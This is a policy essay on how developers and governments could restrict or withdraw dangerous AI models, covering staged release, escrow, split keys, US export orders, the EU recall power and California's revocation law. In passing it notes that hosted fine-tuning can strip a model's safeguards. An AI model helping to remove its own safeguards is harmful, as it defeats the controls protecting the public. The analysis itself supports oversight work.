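Thinking Machines proposes a stage between ordinary hosting and publication, in which customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Customers can choose the training data and methods, while the company keeps the weights, monitors the work and can cut off access. Vetted safety researchers could also examine the model's internal workings. Both kinds of access would expose hazards that a question-and-answer test cannot. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it would benefit if this became standard practice, but the argument is sound. The extra access also carries a risk, because a customer can use hosted fine-tuning to undo a model's safeguards, and the company has to detect this.

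### Recent proposals for tiered release

Several groups have tried to turn these experiments into a general procedure. In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which proposes sorting models into three zones. Developers could publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk stays acceptable even after somebody removes its safeguards. They would give a yellow-zone model a restricted or staged release, such as hosting it while they evaluate whether to publish the weights. They would suspend the release of a red-zone model.

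Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because anyone can modify it and nobody can monitor its use. They recommend judging it by what a well-resourced team could get it to do, and testing it again whenever the developer changes the training, tools or form of release.

The scheme is useful, and it matters that a leading Chinese developer helped write it. But the paper presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, and Z.ai is not a neutral judge of its own release. Choosing a zone also requires an overall judgment about the model's abilities, its likely users, the setting and society's defenses, so two developers could in good faith put the same model in different zones. The one that chose green would publish first.

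Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open. For the most capable ones with clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights. They borrow this approach from medicine, where the UK Biobank and dbGaP, a US archive of genetic data, give sensitive records only to approved scientists who agree to security rules. Other researchers could run experiments on these models in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights.

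The medical comparison gives some reason to think vetting can work, but it is less reassuring about leaks. A stolen genetic database mostly harms the people in it, and few outsiders could do much with it. Many more people could immediately use a stolen model, so the temptation to leak one is greater. The sandbox is the safer half of the proposal because the developer can still close it.

None of these proposals yet specifies which finding would stop a release. Thinking Machines lists this among its open questions, along with what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, and promises a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Until a developer has such a framework, commercial pressure will tend to push it to release the weights on the planned date. A developer could publish a rule before the hosted period begins, so that outsiders can check whether it complies. For example: "We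 will not release the weights if any tester, with or without fine-tuning, gets the model to break into a fully updated browser."

### Ordinary escrow protects the customer

Businesses have used software escrow for decades, for a purpose almost opposite to withdrawal. A hospital that depends on a small company's scheduling program worries that the company will go bankrupt and leave nobody able to repair the program. The hospital needs the source code, the version programmers can read and change, but the company does not want to hand over its main asset. So the two appoint an escrow agent they both trust.

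The arrangement has three parts:

1. **Deposit.** The company gives the agent the source code, the instructions for turning it into a working program, and any passwords or tools required. It repeats this with each new version.
2. **Verification.** The agent checks that the files are complete and readable. For a higher fee, it builds the program from them and confirms that the result matches what the hospital uses.
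3. **Release.** The contract lists the events that entitle the hospital to the code, usually bankruptcy or a failure to maintain the product. The hospital notifies the agent, and the company has a short period in which to object. If it does, an arbitrator or a court decides.

The same contract could cover a hosted AI model. The developer would deposit the weights and the software that runs them, and the agent could verify the deposit by comparing the deposited model's answers with those of the live service. A customer that lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June might want this arrangement, if it had the hardware to run the model.

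Such a contract would be worse for public safety than no contract. It would create another copy of the model that could be stolen. More seriously, a typical release clause takes effect when the supplier stops providing the product. If a developer shut down a hosted model because it was dangerous, the customer could argue that the shutdown entitled it to the weights, so an emergency withdrawal could lead directly to the model's distribution. Any escrow contract for a capable model should therefore exclude safety shutdowns from its release conditions and give the customer a refund or a replacement model instead.

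### Escrow that can refuse

In an escrow arrangement, the developer would encrypt the weights and give the key to an independent agent, which would decide on each application for access. To protect the public, the agent needs the power to refuse applications. If a tester later found a hazard, the agent would reject new applications, but its control over existing users would depend on what it had given them.

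If a developer or escrow agent handed over decrypted weights, it would be in the same position as Meta after it approved LLaMA's first researchers. It could refuse new requests and ask recipients to delete their copies. If it ran the model on its own servers, it could end everyone's access at once. If it let users keep encrypted copies on protected hardware, it could stop them from running the model by refusing to renew their permission.

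A developer that hosts its own model can already do most of this without an agent, but an agent adds independence. A company under pressure from investors might restart a dangerous model too early or avoid looking for hazards. An agent with no share in the revenue would have less reason to do so. The contract could also allow the agent to refuse access only after a published finding, which would reassure customers who fear that a developer might cut them off over a commercial or political quarrel. This protection holds only if the developer cannot publish a spare copy of the weights, so the contract would have to prohibit that and somebody would have to check that the developer complied.

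### The nearest working case

A biosecurity organization in Geneva already runs something like this for research data. In October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and other institutions published a study in *Science* about companies that make DNA to order and screen orders for genes that code for dangerous proteins, such as toxins. The researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign such proteins so that their genetic sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. The screening software missed many of the redesigned sequences. The researchers then worked with its makers to fix it, and the updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to function.

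Other scientists needed the details to check the work and improve the screening, but the same details could help someone evade it. The researchers therefore left the most sensitive data and code out of the published paper and deposited them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and biosecurity experts review the request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to make material public when it is no longer dangerous and provides for a successor if IBBIS closes.

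The last two provisions would be just as useful for AI models. A model that is alarming in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028, and a permanent restriction would then hinder users without any benefit. An agent that holds the only key needs a successor, because otherwise its bankruptcy would withdraw the model by accident.

In other ways, controlling access to this data is much easier than controlling access to a large AI model. Only a few specialists need the protein data, so reviewers can consider each request, and the public can benefit from better screening without seeing the files. A general-purpose model is valuable because millions of people use it directly, and no committee could review them all. IBBIS still cannot recall data it has given to an approved applicant. The arrangement is good evidence that an independent body can control access to hazardous material, and developers of small biological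 design tools could probably use it with few changes.

### Splitting the key

An agent that holds the whole key could lose it, sell it, or give in to a threat. Cryptographers can reduce this risk by dividing the key among several holders so that a minimum number must cooperate to use it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret key is 42. The developer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as y = 42 + 7x, and gives each of three holders one point on it: (1, 49), (2, 56) and (3, 63). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis, but one holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders instead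 of two, the developer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has long used a similar arrangement. Seven people from different countries hold shares that protect the backup of a master security key, and any five of them can restore the key.

For an AI model, the holders might be the developer, a government testing body such as CAISI or AISI, a university, a nonprofit like IBBIS, and a representative of the customers. The number who must agree to grant access determines how easily they can withdraw the model. If any three of the five can grant access, three must refuse to block it. If access takes four, two refusals are enough. A higher number makes withdrawal easier, but it also lets a small minority shut out everyone else, and fewer shares can be lost before access becomes impossible. Three of five seems a reasonable choice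 for routine access, because no single government or company can open or close the model alone.

Splitting the key protects it only until the holders combine their shares. Whoever assembles the complete key could keep a copy, so the holders should combine the shares inside protected hardware or use methods that decrypt the file without assembling the key.

### Who decides, and who loses access

Any access restriction gives somebody power over who may use the best technology. OpenAI complied with the government's request on GPT-5.6 but said the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. OpenAI wanted to sell its model, but the complaint has merit. A list of 20 approved organizations will tend to favor large American companies with good connections, and will probably leave out a small hospital in Kenya that also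 has software to defend.

A gate can be fairer than this if the body that runs it publishes its criteria, gives reasons for each refusal, allows appeals and sets a date when the restriction ends unless renewed. Splitting the keys among holders from several countries also helps. These measures make abuse harder, but they don't address the deeper worry in *Beyond the Binary* that some models may eventually be too capable for any open tier, leaving most of the world without them. Özcan and colleagues suggest that this may nevertheless be the safest course.

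Much of the burden would fall on researchers. NTIA notes that scientists at universities and nonprofits rely on open weights because they have no large models of their own, and that most useful testing requires access to the weights. Vetting takes time, and a doctoral student may not have the institutional support to pass it. Sandboxes and hosted fine-tuning would meet some of these needs. But a student in a sandbox works under the developer's rules, which is awkward if the research might embarrass the developer, and the results are hard for others to reproduce once the sandbox closes. An independent agent would be a better host than the developer. Developers that profit from a model are the obvious source of funding for the agent's staff and computers, provided they cannot choose which projects it approves.

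### Competitors who do not wait

A rival may also publish an equally capable model during a developer's 90-day wait. The rest of the wait would then be nearly pointless, and the developer would lose customers. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives the example of gpt-oss. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Zhang likewise notes that competition between companies and countries discourages any one developer from holding back, and that current tests rarely give enough confidence to justify such a costly decision.

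OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with cyber abilities only months behind the best were already available, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Even a gap of months would leave time for a useful delay, and on some tests the gap has been wide. When American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 exploit tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company with one of those closed models could have waited three months with little fear that an open-weight rival would make the delay pointless.

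Delaying release has less benefit for a developer in the middle of the field. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored slightly below a DeepSeek model that anyone could already download. A longer wait would have kept little from attackers, though it might have revealed another kind of hazard. Delay is most valuable for the model that is clearly ahead, but its developer also gives up the most revenue by waiting. Developers could share that cost by agreeing on a minimum hosted period for their most capable models. However, a company that stayed out would gain customers from those that joined, which would have no way to make it wait.

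## Can governments order a withdrawal that developers cannot achieve alone?

A government can order platforms and cloud companies to drop a model even if they have no contract with its developer, and it can punish those that refuse. But most current government powers bind the developer, so they work well against a hosted model but poorly against published weights. American export rules leave out most published technology, and China has proposed to do the same. The EU can demand a recall, but only from the company that supplied the model.

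### The legal basis of the June order

The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The June 2026 letter was new in covering every foreign national in the world.

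The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

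Both provisions fit the order imperfectly. Under the 2018 Act, several departments are supposed to identify emerging technologies together and give the public a chance to comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. A court might still ask whether anyone had identified AI models as an emerging technology in the way the Act describes. The military intelligence rule fits the government's concerns better, since a hostile spy agency could use a model that writes exploits. But that rule covers particular countries and users, and the order also cut off civilians in Canada.

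#### Is remote access an export?

Someone who uses Fable 5 through the API never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the department's website in June, according to Mayer Brown. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access that the sponsors presumably thought it lacked.

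The government could reply that the old opinions concerned ordinary cloud software, and that a model's answers may contain sensitive technology, such as working exploit code. This is a reasonable argument for controlling answers that do, but a much weaker one for treating every answer, including routine writing help, as an export.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), but dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the suit was about whether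 an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Another customer could bring the same claim after a future order, but would find it hard to win. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a challenger must show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Kessler clearly thinks the power is available. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they skip the government's voluntary process.

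### Why published weights are harder to reach

The military intelligence rule covers only items subject to the export regulations. Those regulations exclude most technology and software that is publicly available without limits on further distribution. A free download from Hugging Face under the MIT license seems to meet that test. The Commerce Department could therefore use the rule against Fable 5, but probably not against the same model with published weights.

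It is unclear whether a letter could even stop an American developer from publishing. Uploading the weights to a public site sends them abroad and makes them published information at the same moment, so the developer could argue that nothing subject to the regulations had left the country.

A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 had the same gap. It controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, and it has not enforced it.

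The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion, because it wrote the regulation. It has already made exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine make gun parts. A similar exception for listed models would make it illegal for Americans to repost the weights without a license. It would not affect foreigners who already had copies abroad or Americans who kept theirs without sharing them. An essay in Just Security argued that export controls on open-source models would probably be "porous and ineffective" and could reduce American influence.

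#### Are weights speech?

An American who wanted to post weights could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts considered a similar problem when the government required licenses to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that making him get a license first was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed in another case that source code is speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

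Weights are a harder case than source code, which programmers read, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. But researchers do study weights and publish their findings, and a developer could argue that a model expresses the developer's choices about how it should answer.

Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them because of what they do. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. The same reasoning could support restricting a model that can break into computers, as long as the restriction did not limit much more speech than necessary.

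Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Courts have traditionally expected officials who license speech to follow clear criteria and decide quickly, with prompt review by a judge. The June letter would not have met these requirements. In a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that the most important legal questions in AI "all relate to the First Amendment".

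#### Models that come from abroad

Export law governs what leaves the United States, so it does little about a Chinese model that Americans download. The Entity List, which officials often mention as a threat, restricts American exports to the companies on it but does not forbid anyone to use their products. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, and Hugging Face still hosted its GLM-5.3 model the following year.

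Treasury sanctions could go further and forbid Americans from doing business with a company. But the emergency powers law behind most sanctions exempts "information or informational materials", and a court would have to decide whether a weights file qualifies.

The closest precedent may be the 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The Commerce Department barred it from selling or updating its software in the United States but did not penalize people who kept using it. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so most customers had good reason to switch. GLM-5.3 needs no updates, so a similar ban would leave existing copies as useful as before.

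### What duties on hosts could add

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Download platforms and cloud companies are obvious candidates. A legal duty would bind them even if copyright does not protect the weights or they have no contract with the developer, which are the two main gaps in a developer's own powers.

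Such a law might work as follows:

1. A government testing body publishes a finding about a model, and an agency lists the model together with the hashes of its files.
2. Large download platforms block those files and remove derivatives when the agency identifies them.
3. Companies that sell access to the model stop serving it.
4. Companies that rent out computers close an account if the agency shows them that the customer is running the model.

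The fourth duty would be the hardest to apply, because legislators would have to decide whether a company that rents out bare servers must check what runs on them. One possible compromise comes from American law on child abuse images, which requires online services to report the images they discover but not to search for them. The same limit here would protect customers' privacy but leave the agency to find most of the users itself. Checking customers' identities would help, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies do this for their foreign customers.

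These duties would also tend to make platforms remove too much, because a platform could be fined for hosting a listed model but not for removing a harmless one. The agency could reduce this risk by listing specific files and protecting platforms that rely on the list in good faith. It should also let approved security researchers keep access to listed models.

Political resistance is considerable. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models while Washington was discussing liability for companies that host Chinese ones. Many of the signatories make money from open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. MacCarthy agrees with them that banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but says the campaign went too far if its aim was to exempt these models from duties to reduce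 risk.

### What a recall means in the EU

The EU has the widest power on paper. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider (European Commission, *Article 93*). This is formally a request, but a provider that refuses risks a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

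The article allows these measures "where necessary and appropriate", without specifying how dangerous a model must be. The Commission can demand safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, but the article does not repeat that condition for a recall. A passage from the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, presents recall as one way to enforce the provider's obligations. A court would therefore probably expect evidence of a breach and ask whether a milder measure could have dealt with it.

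The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. Later amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not the enforcement powers over general-purpose models (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No recall had been reported by early December.

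The AI Office would also need to discover the hazard. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

#### Applying the word to downloaded files

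The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available. Recall means getting a system back from the businesses using it, taking it out of service, or disabling it.

For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall would both mean closing the service to European users. For Llama 4, withdrawal would mean that Meta deleted its uploads or blocked European downloads. A recall would require Meta to disable copies on other people's machines, which it cannot do. But the definition covers any measure "aiming to" achieve this, so the Commission could reasonably accept an honest attempt. Meta might post a warning on the model's page, write to the licensees it knows and ask platforms to remove other people's copies.

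Ordinary product recalls work much the same way. The maker of a faulty car seat publishes a notice and offers a refund, but some seats stay in use. Unlike parents, who want a safe car seat, an attacker wants the model that the Commission is recalling.

Article 93 also applies only to providers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only after using more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Most people who fine-tune or repost a model use far less. To reach their copies, European authorities would probably have to use the Digital Services Act, which lets them order platforms to act against illegal content. A recalled model might count as illegal content, but nobody has tested that argument.

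### California's 96-hour rule

California already has a law that requires developers to revoke licenses. Its AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must build in a hidden disclosure that identifies images, video and audio as AI-made. If a provider licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep that feature working. A provider that knows a licensee has removed the feature must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

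A missing disclosure feature triggers the law, so a company that kept the hidden label in its images could comply fully while offering a very dangerous model, such as one that could break into computers. The law also does not cover text, which leaves out GLM-5.3 and most other models that raise concerns about cyberattacks.

A legislature could still adapt California's design for withdrawal by replacing the trigger with a published finding about a dangerous capability. California's law requires the licensee directly to stop, so the duty does not depend on whether copyright protects the weights. The deadline is much shorter than the 14 days in the sample hazard clause. But the adapted law would still reach only licensees the provider knew about, and a developer would have to stop using licenses such as MIT.

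A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it also forbids platforms that offer weights or source code for download to knowingly make available a generative AI system that lacks the required disclosures. This second duty matters more for open-weight models because it applies to the platform whether or not the original developer cooperates. A provider that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a licensee ignores a revocation, the state can seek a court order and its legal costs.

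| Power | Status in early December 2026 | Who must act | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order to one developer | Used in June, then lifted; no court ruling | The developer | Little or none if the weights are public |
| EU Article 93 | In force since August 2; no reported recall | The model's provider | Depends on the provider's efforts |
| California revocation duty | Start date August 2, 2026 | Large providers and their licensees | The licensee must stop using the system |
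| California duty on download platforms | Starts January 1, 2027 | The platform | None |
| China's proposed export controls | Consultation closed November 15 | The exporter | None; published technology is excluded |

### The argument in Washington

The American debate in 2026 was mostly about competition with China. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". One source close to the administration said leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

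Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign models because American companies have good reasons to use them. The models are cheaper and run on a company's own hardware, and GLM-5.2 had just helped Hugging Face investigate an attack. But Uren also expects frequent releases of highly capable open models to end, because both governments can see what such models will soon be able to do.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the administration had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put any developer on the Entity List over distillation. Restrictions on government purchasing had gone further, but they limit who uses a model in official work and have little to do with withdrawing it from the public.

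Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House also exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary testing framework. The framework asks developers to submit closed models with the most advanced cyber abilities before release. Open-weight models might face review later if they made a large advance, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

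For the purposes of withdrawal, exempting open models from testing seems backwards. Testing before release is the last good opportunity to stop an open model, whereas a developer can still switch off a closed one if the testers miss something. The exemption has a practical defense, because the framework is meant for frontier models and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. That defense will weaken if the gap continues to shrink.

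### What Beijing has proposed

China's government wants both open models and control over them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argues that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Earlier that month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described talks between officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new export limits.

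On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The proposal would prohibit exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and would require licenses to export technology for finding software flaws with AI. Companies releasing controlled AI technology as open source would normally get an automatic license, approved almost as soon as they file. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, also report that technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

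The ministries' view of remote access is almost the opposite of the one in the June letter to Anthropic. Under their proposal, selling foreigners access to a restricted model through an API is not an export of the model, but installing it on a foreign customer's own machines generally is. The distinction matches how much control the Chinese company keeps, since it can still close an API.

It is less clear how the rules would treat the next model like GLM-5.3. Its developer could easily publish it under the automatic license if officials classed its abilities as finding flaws, but presumably could not publish it at all if they decided that it contained prohibited technology for writing malicious code. The proposal does not name GLM-5.3, and the exemption for public technology would protect the copies already in circulation. Companies have had to register some exports since October 16, but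 the final list was still pending on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

### Should governments have this power?

Supporters of government withdrawal orders have a good basic argument. A developer may ignore a hazard because its product is profitable, and a government may know from its intelligence agencies that somebody is already exploiting the model. Only a government can compel a platform that has no agreement with the developer to remove the model. Even Anthropic accepted such a power in principle when it objected to the June order.

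Critics object first to the lack of a standard. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told another member in reply that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. He is right, and a fixed threshold can quickly become outdated, but a developer cannot prepare for a rule it has never seen. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that concern it, using an existing category for newly controlled items. This would give developers notice without years of rulemaking.

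Officials could also use the power to punish a company they dislike. The June order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. In the separate dispute over the designation, a federal judge examined the documents the government offered to justify its actions and wrote that "The record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

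Two weeks after the June order, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which suggests a wider concern about cyber abilities. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own. If a government keeps its reasons secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has good grounds for treating two companies differently.

Users abroad have the least protection. A hospital in Brazil that lost Fable 5 in June had no vote in the United States and no practical way to appeal. Lawfare describes two alternatives that appeared within days. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could run regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, though it must have begun work on it before the order.

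A government's order also applies only within its borders. If the EU made Hugging Face remove a model, Europeans could still look for it on ModelScope, a Chinese download site. Cooperation between governments would therefore help more than a stricter law from any one of them. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They could use the channel to share a finding about a dangerous open-weight model, then ask the main platforms in both countries to remove it on the same day. Neither government has announced such a plan.
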